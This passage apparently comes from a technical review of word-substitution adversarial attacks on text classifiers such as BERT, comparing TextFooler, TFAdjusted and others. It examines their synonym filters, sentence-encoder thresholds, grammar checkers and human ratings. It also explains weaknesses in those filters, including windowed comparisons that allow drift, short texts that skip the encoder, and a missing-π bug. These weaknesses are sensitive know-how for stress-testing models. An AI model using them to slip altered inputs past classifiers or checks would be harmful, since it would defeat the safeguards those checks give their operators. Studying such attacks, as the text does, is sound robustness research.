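By the published figures, most altered texts kept their label and much of their meaning. But the ratings rose between the draft and the published paper, while the attack results on both datasets stayed the same, and the paper doesn't explain why. New judges are unlikely to explain the rise, because the grammar scores for the original texts are identical to two decimal places in both versions. Jin and colleagues may have had a different set of altered texts rated. Until the rise is explained, the published ratings are weak evidence that the limits worked.

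Even at the published 85% for SNLI, the label changed for 15% of pairs. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between readers, since in the draft the judges' labels for unaltered SNLI pairs matched the dataset's labels only 68% of the time. The rest may be cases where the attack changed the correct answer, in which case the 4.0% accuracy understates how well BERT did.

The choice of texts to rate also favours the attack. On MR, the attack changed fewer words to fool the LSTM than to fool BERT, so the reviews altered for the LSTM were probably milder. Nobody rated the AG News texts, where the attack on BERT changed 22% of the words.

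One of the published examples is a fair test of the classifier. BERT had to judge whether a sentence followed from a picture caption about a child holding a beach ball. When TextFooler changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", BERT's answer changed from neutral to entailment. Another example is less clearly fair, because TextFooler changed "contrived situations" in a negative review to "engineered circumstances", which loses some of the criticism.

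A third example seems to have its original and attacked versions swapped. The text labelled as the original contains "cuts to the knot" and "face your scares", while the text labelled as the attack has the natural phrases "cuts to the core" and "face your fears". If so, the reviewer wrote "the big metaphorical wave", which Jin and colleagues quote as evidence of smooth output.

### Three kinds of error

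In the draft, Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error that the attack makes. One is choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. For example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "prove", which is close to "testify", but here it means "let someone see". The part-of-speech check allows the swap because both words are verbs. It doesn't compare verb endings, so "shows" could become "testify" instead of "testifies".

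Grammatical errors are also frequent, according to the draft. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". "Biking" can be a noun or a verb, and if the tagger labels it a noun, "motorcycle" passes the part-of-speech check. TextAttack's version makes such errors more likely because it allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. In another case, "A boy is sitting still" became "A boy is sitting anymore". Jin and colleagues suggest adding hand-written rules to catch these errors.

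The remaining kind depends on the task. Suppose the first sentence, "a kid with red hat is running", entails the second, "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, the correct answer becomes neutral, because the kid might be a boy. A victim model that outputs "neutral" is right, but the attack counts the changed output as a success. In a film review, the same swap would rarely affect the sentiment.

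A stricter distance threshold is a poor way to fix this error. Replacing "kid" with the more general "person" would preserve the entailment, while replacing it with the more specific "girl" breaks it. Cosine similarity doesn't reflect that difference because it is the same whichever word replaces the other. Someone testing an entailment classifier therefore needs a separate rule against replacements that narrow the meaning.

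## Filtering by context, sentence meaning and grammar

A word-distance test ignores context, so attacks add filters that use the surrounding text. Alzantot's attack uses a language model, TextFooler uses a part-of-speech check and a sentence encoder, and TFAdjusted adds a grammar checker. None of these filters queries the victim model, but each makes errors that an attack can exploit.

### Part of speech and language models

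A part-of-speech check uses information that word distance lacks. It can reject the verb "afford" as a replacement for the adjective "expensive", however close their vectors are.

The part-of-speech check misses wrong forms within a word class, as with "testify" for "shows". In another example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "their computer animated faces are very expressive" to "their computer animated face are very affective". "Face" and "faces" are both nouns, but "face" doesn't agree with "are". With the sentence encoder switched off, the attack produced "their computer animated faces are very diction", where a noun replaces an adjective. The check should have rejected this, and Jin and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. TextFooler relies on an automatic tagger, which may mislabel words in a sentence that no longer makes sense.

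An attacker can use a language model to reject replacements that are the right part of speech but don't fit their context. For instance, replacing "ride" with "motorbike" swaps one noun for another, but "surprisingly sappy motorbike" is a very improbable phrase. How well this works depends on how much of the text the model uses and how large a drop in probability the attacker allows.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) filters replacements with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. The filter rejects a replacement if its log-probability is more than 2.0 below the original word's. If the logarithms are natural, the original word can be at most about 7.4 times as probable as its replacement. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so a filter that scores only the replaced word doesn't account for the words after it. Such a filter would probably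 miss the error in "regarded the acting horrific", where "as" is missing later in the phrase.

Language models are also a poor check on meaning, because a fluent sentence can mean the opposite of the original. Morris's filter accepted a change from "it may please those who love movies" to "it may displease those who hate movies".

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, on the outputs of both attacks. It detected more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. This fits the idea that a language model preserves grammar better than a part-of-speech check, but the attacks also differed in their distance thresholds, victim models and datasets. The genetic attack also capped the number of changed words, which leaves fewer places for errors.

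### What the sentence encoder adds

A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one vector. Because the rest of the passage affects that vector, the filter can catch a replacement that suits the wrong sense of a word.

Jin and colleagues tested the filter by removing it and attacking BERT again. Each cell gives the result with the filter, then without it.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries | Sentence similarity |
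|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% → 6.2% | 16.7% → 14.8% | 166 → 131 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% → 11.2% | 6.1% → 4.0% | 1,134 → 884 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| SNLI | 4.0% → 3.6% | 18.5% → 18.3% | 60 → 57 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% → 7.9% | 15.2% → 14.5% | 78 → 70 | 0.57 → 0.56 |

Without the filter, the attack succeeded slightly more often and needed fewer changes. On MR, the success rate rose from about 87% to 93%.

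Removing the filter also made the replacements worse by the encoder's measure. On IMDB, the attack changed about a third fewer words, yet similarity still fell. The average loss of similarity per changed word roughly doubled, from about 0.011 to 0.021.

This is weaker evidence about meaning than it appears, because the same encoder (USE) filtered and scored the texts. Removing the filter should lower USE similarity whether or not readers would notice a difference, and nobody rated the unfiltered texts.

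Jin and colleagues print two examples, the "diction" sentence and one from a review that describes a film as "like a south of the border melrose place". With the filter, TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot". Without it, TextFooler chose "mise", which English uses mainly in borrowed French phrases and which makes no sense here. "Spot" is clearly the better synonym, but *Melrose Place* is a television drama and "melrose spot" no longer names it, so the filter still let through a change that loses the comparison.

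### What a similarity limit of 0.5 means

The strictness of the filter depends on how the attack calculates similarity. In the paper, Jin and colleagues call ε a preset threshold and describe the measure as cosine similarity. According to comments in TextAttack, the released code uses the angle θ between the two vectors instead, with a limit of 0.5. Angular similarity is normally

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

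where θ is in radians, so it runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to 0 for opposite ones. The comments say that the original code leaves out the division by π. Its condition is therefore $1 - \theta \geq 0.5$, which allows an angle of at most 0.5 radians. TextAttack reproduces this limit with the correct formula by setting the threshold to $1 - 0.5/\pi \approx 0.841$.

The table shows how much the meaning of "0.5" varies.

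| How the attack uses 0.5 | Greatest angle | Least cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Angular similarity of at least 0.5 | 90° | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 |
| Squared distance of at most 0.5 (unit-length vectors) | 41° | 0.75 |
| $1 - \theta$ of at least 0.5, without π | 29° | 0.878 |

The missing π made the filter much stricter. Correcting the formula but keeping the 0.5 would allow vectors at right angles, so the filter would reject very little. The table includes a squared-distance row because TextAttack's encoder code has an option described as Euclidean distance but calculated without the square root. Its word-distance filter has the same mismatch.

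Different encoders can give the same pair of texts different scores, so a threshold chosen for one encoder may be too strict or too loose for another. TextAttack, for example, loads version 3 of USE by default and version 5 of a larger model on request. A report should name the encoder and its version along with the measure and the limit.

### Why comparing a small window allows drift

TextFooler compares at most 15 words of the text, the changed word and up to seven on each side, because, as Morris explains, one swap has less effect on the encoding as the text gets longer. A bad replacement might hardly change the vector for a 200-word review, but it has more effect in a 15-word window. Morris nevertheless encoded the full text in his own experiments because the developers of USE had trained it on full inputs.

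A window misses the combined effect of changes that are far apart. If an attack replaces word 20 and then word 40, the second comparison covers only words 33 to 47. Two changes that alter the meaning only in combination may therefore both pass.

TextFooler adds to the problem by comparing each new version of the text with the previous one. (Jin and colleagues' paper describes a comparison with the original text, and Chiang and Lee list the attack that way, but TextAttack's recipe explicitly turns that comparison off.) Each swap can therefore turn the vector by up to 0.5 radians from its direction after the last swap. If the windows cover the same words, the cosine to the original can fall as low as 0.878 after one swap, 0.54 after two and 0.07 after three. As with word distance, real drift will usually be smaller.

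The 2019 results are consistent with drift. In the attacks on BERT, the average similarity of the finished texts ranged from 0.45 on SNLI to 0.86 on IMDB. If these figures are cosines, as the paper's description implies, every average is below the 0.878 required of each swap. But they may come from the formula without π, in which case the AG News average of 0.57 would be a cosine of about 0.91, above that minimum.

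A tester can reduce drift by comparing the altered text with the original, which takes one setting in TextAttack. This comparison includes earlier changes, but only those inside the current window. Encoding the full text includes every change, but each one then affects the similarity score less. Running both checks, with separate thresholds, would cover more cases than either alone.

The window also causes a problem when a search changes several words at once, as in the crossover step of a genetic algorithm. TextAttack's code centres the window on only one of the newly changed words, so changes outside it go unchecked. A comment in the code marks this as work still to do.

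### Why the filter made little difference on SNLI

Removing the encoder barely changed the SNLI results. After-attack accuracy had little room to fall from 4.0%, but similarity dropped by only 0.01 when it could have fallen much further. Jin and colleagues explain in a footnote that sentences in the entailment datasets generally have fewer than 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and that USE is less sensitive to changes in meaning in such short texts.

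Another possible explanation is that the filter rarely ran. TextAttack's recipe skips the encoder for any text with fewer than 15 words and gives the changed version a similarity of 1, so it always passes. The second sentences in SNLI average eight words. If the 2019 code had the same rule and counted only the second sentence, it would have skipped the encoder for nearly all of SNLI and much of MultiNLI, where they average 11. TextAttack's developers based other settings, including the list of stop words, on the released code, so they may have taken this rule from it too.

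The low average similarity on SNLI, 0.45, supports this explanation. The attack changed about 1.5 words per text on average. With the filter on, one change can't bring the cosine below 0.878, and two can't bring it below 0.54. An average of 0.45 is therefore too low if the filter applied to every text and the reported figures are cosines. If the figures come from the formula without π, 0.45 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85, which two permitted changes could easily produce.

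The "melrose place" and "expressive" examples have only eight and seven words, yet the filter changed the outcome in both. If these are complete reviews, the 2019 filter did apply to short texts. But they may be excerpts from longer reviews, in which case they are not evidence about the rule.

TextAttack's version probably skips fewer SNLI pairs, because the library joins both sentences of a pair into one string. The recipe would skip the pair "Two bearded men sit side by side" and "Two men are sitting down", which has 12 words, but it would make the comparison for the pair about the child with the beach ball, which has 18. The window could then include words from the first sentence, which the attack can't change, and these would tend to raise the similarity.

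Repeating the SNLI ablation with the skip turned off would show which explanation is right. The sentence filter does nothing for texts shorter than 15 words, so anyone using the recipe on tweets, headlines or short reviews should count how many fall below that length.

### What sentence similarity misses

Chiang and Lee tested whether USE can separate good replacements from bad ones. They took the AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked and, at one to ten of the positions it had changed, put in random words of a single type, such as matched-sense synonyms, antonyms or frequent words from the news dataset. They then compared each result with the original, using the same 15-word window.

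Similarity fell as the number of replacements grew, but it stayed above roughly 0.80 even when all the replacements were random frequent words. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms, and synonyms scored the same whether they matched the right sense of the word or the wrong one. Inflected and derived forms scored highest. The scores for the different types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid replacements from invalid ones.

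A minimum similarity of 0.878 would reject some texts with many random words, since their average similarity is lower. But if the attack compares each version with the previous one, it measures only the latest swap, and one swap lowers similarity less than several do. The attack could then make several bad replacements without failing the test.

Chiang and Lee attribute the result to word overlap. USE tends to give similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, as the original and altered texts do in a substitution attack. Other encoders behaved much the same, and similarity scores were even higher for full texts than for windows.

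This also limits what an attacker can learn about an encoder from a standard benchmark. Morris and colleagues note that USE scores 0.782 on the STS Benchmark, which tests how well similarity scores match human ratings, while a version of BERT trained for the task scores 0.865. BERT's higher score is encouraging but doesn't establish that the encoder can detect one wrong word in an otherwise identical text.

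A short example from Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, shows the problem clearly. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" instead gives 0.89, so the opposite opinion scores slightly higher than an odd form of the same one. Both pass a limit of 0.878. (In TextAttack's recipe, both would pass without any comparison, because the sentence has only five words.)

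Counter-fitted vectors make this error less likely, so the distance threshold and the encoder partly complement each other, but neither separates the senses of a word well.

### Attacks on the encoder itself

When an altered text gets a new label and passes the encoder's similarity check, either the victim or the encoder may be wrong. Morris calls the text a first-order adversarial example if its meaning is unchanged and the victim mislabels it. If the encoder accepts a text whose meaning has changed, he calls it a second-order example, whether or not the victim's label is correct.

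In one example, the first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changed the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the victim model correctly changed its output from entailment to contradiction. The two versions' USE similarity was still high enough to pass, so an ordinary attack would have counted the new output as an error.

Morris measured how easily an encoder can be fooled by attacking it directly:

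1. Replace words with their WordNet antonyms, using the GPT-2 filter to keep the text fluent.
2. Count a success if at least three words have changed and the similarity is still at or above ε.
3. Separately, attack a classifier with WordNet synonyms under the same encoder and the same ε, and count the successes as first-order examples.
4. Repeat both attacks at many values of ε and plot the first-order success rate against the second-order rate.

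A good encoder lets through many synonym attacks before it lets through many antonym attacks. Morris measures this with a score called ACCS, where higher is better. ACCS is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two maximum success rates. For example, if the area is 0.105 and the maximum rates are 0.7 and 0.3, ACCS is 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5.

He compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using vectors that depend on context. The tests covered three classifiers on each of three datasets, with 100 texts per dataset.

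| Dataset | ACCS with USE | ACCS with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.68–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.42–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| MR | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |

USE scored higher in all nine comparisons, although one difference on MR was only 0.001. At any threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the victim model.

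The test does not support so strong a conclusion. His first-order count depends on WordNet synonyms preserving meaning, but Chiang and Lee found that most of the synonyms in one WordNet attack were for the wrong sense. His second-order attack had to replace at least three words with listed antonyms, which is harder than an ordinary attack's task. Replacing "manned rocket" with "desolate bomb" changes the meaning without using an antonym, so this test would never produce it. ACCS is more useful for choosing between encoders than for estimating how many of an attack's successes are valid.

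### An encoder trained on labelled data

Herel and colleagues argue that encoders, like ordinary word vectors, confuse opposites because much of their training consists of predicting text from its context. Their alternative, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE), encodes a text by averaging the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives the "good" and "bad" sentences a cosine of 0.63, and the "good" and "tasty" sentences 0.95.

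Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and chose the seven by testing combinations on 400 pairs of texts that people had already rated. Adding more made the results worse. One classifier that hurt performance had learned to tell formal English from slang, a distinction that doesn't help separate synonyms from antonyms.

They then ran TextFooler with each encoder on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. The victim models were versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. For each combination of encoder and dataset, five people rated 100 successful outputs from 1 to 4 for how close they were in meaning to the original texts. An output counted as preserving the meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5. The judged success rate is the share of attacks that both fooled the victim and met this standard.

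| Dataset | Success, USE | Judged success, USE | Success, SPE | Judged success, SPE | Judged success, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 37.5% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% | 38.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% | 7.2% |

On film reviews, about 43% of the successful texts kept their meaning with USE, compared with 69% with SPE. On Yelp, the figures were about 8% and 42%. SPE lowered the ordinary success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points but raised the judged rate on every dataset. Comparing the filters only by the ordinary rate would therefore rank the better one lower.

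BERTScore did much better than USE on hate speech, slightly worse on offensive tweets and film reviews, and equally well on Yelp. These results are more mixed than Morris's nine out of nine for USE, so ACCS alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

SPE has an advantage on the reviews because its seven classifiers include one trained on Yelp reviews and another on film-review sentiment. The filter can reject swaps partly because they look like changes of sentiment. This helps remove swaps that reverse an opinion, but it may also remove valid swaps that fool sentiment classifiers in general. The remaining successes would then mainly show weaknesses specific to the classifier under attack. This advantage can't explain all of SPE's gains, since none of its classifiers was for hate speech or offensive language.

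The comparison also used different thresholds, 0.95 for SPE and TextFooler's setting for USE. A stricter limit on USE would probably raise the share of good texts but could remove most of the attack's successes. Under TFAdjusted's stricter rules, the success rate on film reviews was 0.3% with USE and 12.6% with SPE, and the judges accepted nearly all of the successful texts from SPE.

The judges had instructions to ignore typos and grammatical inconsistencies, so these results concern only meaning. Even with SPE, more than half of the successful Yelp attacks failed to preserve meaning.

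### The grammar checker

A grammar checker can catch errors, such as a wrong verb ending, that neither word distance nor a sentence encoder is likely to reject. TFAdjusted uses LanguageTool to reject any text with new errors. LanguageTool combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model for commonly confused words.

Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool on 1,039 AG News texts in which it had found no errors. They changed verb forms with a rule designed to make each sentence ungrammatical. This introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per text, but LanguageTool flagged an average of only 0.97 errors, about 22% as many.

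One flagged error is enough to reject a text, so the filter rejects texts with several mistakes more often than this percentage. But TFAdjusted applies the checker at every step of its search, usually when only one word is new. If LanguageTool catches single wrong verbs at the same rate, roughly four out of five would pass.

The search also makes the errors that the checker misses more common in the final texts. Suppose a word has ten candidates, two good and eight ungrammatical, and the checker removes six of the bad ones, leaving two good and two bad. If the bad ones are more likely to change the victim's prediction, the attack will select them more often, and more than 50% of its replacements will be ungrammatical. This is one likely reason wrong verb forms are so common in TFAdjusted's texts.

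It also affects the grammar measurements earlier in this section. Morris and colleagues counted errors with LanguageTool, so the true shares of texts with new errors are probably higher than the 50% and 32% they found. For the same reason, an attack that uses LanguageTool as a filter needs a different method to assess its grammar. TextAttack also offers a filter based on CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. This filter could serve as a second check alongside human readers.

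Chiang and Lee recommend testing every filter on the kind of abnormal text that attacks produce. Before running an attack, a tester can take a few dozen texts from the target dataset and put deliberate errors in them: a wrong verb form, an antonym, a synonym for the wrong sense and an unrelated word. The rate at which each filter accepts each type of error shows where an extra rule is needed. A language model used to judge meaning needs the same test before it replaces USE.

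## Setting thresholds from human judgement and counting the cost

Every filter described so far needs a threshold, and most developers picked theirs by trial. Morris and colleagues instead had people rate the output of TextFooler and the genetic attack, used further ratings to choose stricter limits, and then measured how many attacks still succeeded.

### How people rated the two attacks

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful outputs at random and collected ten ratings of each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Raters saw the original and altered passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to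 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree").

TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. TextFooler also fell short on each dataset, with 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp.

The genetic attack scored lower even though its word-distance limit is stricter. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler scored higher because of its sentence encoder. The number of changed words may also have contributed. In the original papers, the genetic attack changed 14.7% of the words in an IMDB review, while TextFooler changed 6.1% when attacking BERT.

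Raters often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer, so the score for a single text is unreliable. The average score for an attack on one dataset is much more reliable because it is based on 1,000 ratings.

In a separate test, people read a shuffled mix of original and altered MR reviews and judged which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals.

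### Why the wording of the question matters

Earlier studies reported higher scores. TextFooler's developers asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar and reported a score of 0.91 out of 1 for MR. Morris and colleagues' score of 3.37 for MR is equivalent to 0.59 on that scale.

Morris and colleagues blame the word "similar". A substitution attack leaves most of a sentence's words unchanged, so the new sentence looks similar to the original even if it means something different. "The plot is dull" and "the plot is superb" are similar sentences, but nobody would agree that the change preserves the meaning. Mechanical Turk's ready-made form for this kind of task asks about similarity, so researchers who use it will tend to overestimate how well an attack preserves meaning.

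The explanation is plausible, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.59 is a poor measure of the wording's effect. The two sets of reviews came from attacks on different victim models, and the draft of the TextFooler paper gives 0.67 instead of 0.91. If the draft figure is correct, the wording may have had very little effect. Asking the same raters both questions about the same texts would show how much the wording matters, but Morris and colleagues report no such comparison.

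### Choosing 0.9 and 0.98

To set the word threshold, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02 and chose a threshold of 0.9 based on the average answer in each group.

They then kept the word threshold at 0.9 and generated attacks with five sentence thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99. For each threshold, ten people rated each of 100 altered texts, using the same question as before. They chose 0.98 because the average rating reached "agree" there. Their sentence vectors came from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity in meaning, while TextFooler's came from USE, so the 0.98 can't be compared directly with TextFooler's 0.878.

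TFAdjusted is TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and a grammar checker. The procedure has some limits that affect how far its settings apply elsewhere:

- The word ratings had no context, so they can't account for a word's sense in a particular text.
- The sentence threshold was tested only with a word threshold of 0.9. A looser word threshold with a stricter sentence threshold might have earned the same ratings and allowed more attacks.
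- An average of 4 still leaves room for some texts that raters thought had changed in meaning.

### What the stricter limits cost

The next table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted as attacks on BERT. Each cell gives TextFooler's result, then TFAdjusted's. Nobody rated the meaning of the SNLI and MultiNLI outputs.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Texts with new grammar errors |
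|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% → 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% → 0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% → 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% → 0% |
| MR | 86.6% → 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% → 0% |
| SNLI | 94.5% → 7.2% | – | 26.7% → 0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% → 14.8% | – | 20.1% → 0% |

The success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The ratings rose to about 4, with Yelp just below. On MR, people's accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The grammar figures are zero because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the errors, and it misses many errors.

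Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to current synonym attacks if the changes have to preserve meaning and grammar. This doesn't follow, because the stricter limits remove good examples as well as bad ones. The paper prints ten randomly chosen attacks on MR reviews, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the lost successes had changed the meaning, for example from "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough" and from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But the limits also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

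The film-review results from Herel and colleagues suggest that this loss can be large. With USE, their judges accepted the output of 41.5% of TextFooler's attacks, but only 0.3% of attacks succeeded under TFAdjusted's rules, so nearly all of the acceptable examples disappeared along with the bad ones. The judges' standard was easier to meet than "agree". TFAdjusted's success rate therefore measures how often this search succeeds under these limits. The number of harmless changes that fool the classifier could be much higher.

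### Removing one constraint at a time

Morris and colleagues also ran TFAdjusted with each constraint removed in turn. These are the attack success rates:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
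| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

(The paper gives TFAdjusted's success on MultiNLI as 14.8% in one table and 14.3% in another.)

Removing the word threshold has by far the largest effect. The attack still takes its candidates from the 50 nearest neighbours, but nothing else limits word distance. On IMDB it then succeeds slightly more often than the original TextFooler, despite a sentence threshold of 0.98 and a grammar checker.

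The table shows how many successful attacks each constraint prevents, but without ratings, we don't know how many of the extra texts were bad. A filter that rejected texts at random would also lower the success rate, so this result doesn't show that the word threshold is the most useful constraint.

The effect of removing one constraint also depends on the others. Berger and colleagues report that words have an average of only 0.72 neighbours at a cosine threshold of 0.9, so most words in a text have no replacement left to filter. The grammar checker's effect of less than two points may therefore only reflect how few ungrammatical candidates reach it. With a word threshold of 0.5, it could reject far more candidates.

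### Requiring every swap to preserve the meaning

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and for Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. The attacks were TextFooler, the WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues, and BERT-Attack and BAE, which both take their candidates from BERT. Raters judged single swaps instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five people rated each of another 100 swaps shown in an 11-word window. The scale ran from 1 to 7, and Hauser and colleagues counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree".

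| Attack | Valid swaps, without context | Valid swaps, in context | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% | About 4% |
| WordNet attack | 21% | 13% | Slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% | About 1% |

The WordNet attack loses the most when raters see the context, as we would expect from an attack that often picks synonyms for the wrong sense.

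The last column is a calculation. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the estimate is

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. If every attack changed three or more words, at most 1.4% would be valid, so most of TextFooler's 4% must come from texts with only one or two changes.

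The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps aren't independent, but argue that the estimate is probably too generous, because attacks give less weight to meaning in the earlier swaps than in the last one, and because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each is acceptable alone.

The estimate may also be too low, because some texts are easier to change harmlessly than others, so valid swaps probably cluster. Suppose half of all texts allow valid swaps 48% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 24%, but the share of valid two-word attacks is 11.5%, twice what the formula gives. The sample is also small. With 100 swaps, a measured 24% is compatible with a true share of about 16% to 32%.

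The definition of a valid attack matters more than either problem. An attack that changes five words in a 40-word review counts as invalid if raters doubt one of the changes, even if someone reading the whole review would think it meant the same thing. The 96% is therefore a good reason to distrust the claim that TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. It is weaker evidence about how often the meaning of a whole text changes, and it doesn't measure how often the correct label changes.

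### Thresholds between the two extremes

Hauser and colleagues criticise the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds because their own raters accepted many swaps with lower scores. Raters were more likely to accept a swap as word similarity and sentence similarity rose, but no clear cutoff separated good swaps from bad ones. The researchers tried several intermediate settings with TextFooler and changed its sentence check so that it always compared the altered text with the original.

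| Least word cosine | Least sentence cosine (USE) | Compared with | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original text | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original text | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original text | 7.5% | 11.1% |

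The second and third rows have the same thresholds and differ only in which text the attack uses for comparison. This change cuts the success rate on AG News by 60 percentage points, so most of TextFooler's successes there depended on drifting away from the original a little at a time. The sentence check prevents almost nothing when TextFooler runs normally.

These results also qualify the ablation of TFAdjusted. In that ablation, the word threshold prevented more successful attacks than the sentence threshold did, but here, with the word threshold at 0.5, a sentence check against the original text removes most successful attacks by itself. The effect of each check therefore depends on how strict the other one is.

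Nobody rated the texts from these intermediate settings, so we don't know which setting produces the most acceptable examples. A tester can compare them by multiplying the success rate by the share of outputs that people accept. The result is the share of attacks that produce an acceptable adversarial example, which is a better basis for setting a threshold than either number alone.

### Does an attack have to preserve the meaning or only the label?

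A defender of these attacks can reply that requiring substitutions to preserve the full meaning is too strict. If a review is still clearly negative, a classifier that labels it positive has made a mistake, however odd the new words are.

The best test of this reply is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a survey of 378 people about more than 3,000 texts. The texts were film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, and nine attacks had altered them to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also compared some altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

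| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| WordNet attack | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |

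The "faster genetic attack" is the variant by Jia and colleagues.

The evidence supports the reply well for TextFooler and the genetic attack. Readers labelled the altered reviews almost as accurately as the originals, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, though with roughly 210 judgements per attack, the test could have missed a drop of a few points. But when the same readers rated how well the meaning was preserved, their ratings fell between "somehow" and "almost". An attack can therefore damage a review's meaning and still leave its sentiment clear.

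The measured success rate depends heavily on the standard used. TextFooler's success rate on short Yelp reviews is about 90%. It falls to about 78% if we count only texts that readers still label correctly, using the 85.9% from the table, and to less than 4% if we count only attacks in which every swap passes the test by Hauser and colleagues. These figures are rough because the two studies used different samples, but the gap is far too wide for sampling to explain.

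The genetic attack scored higher than TextFooler for meaning in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, whereas Morris and colleagues found the opposite. The number of changed words is a likely reason. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across levels of change up to 40%, but the genetic attack stopped at 20%, so TextFooler's sample included more heavily altered texts. They also found that texts preserved less of the original meaning as more words changed. Sampling evenly makes that effect easier to study, but the averages then don't describe the texts each attack would normally produce.

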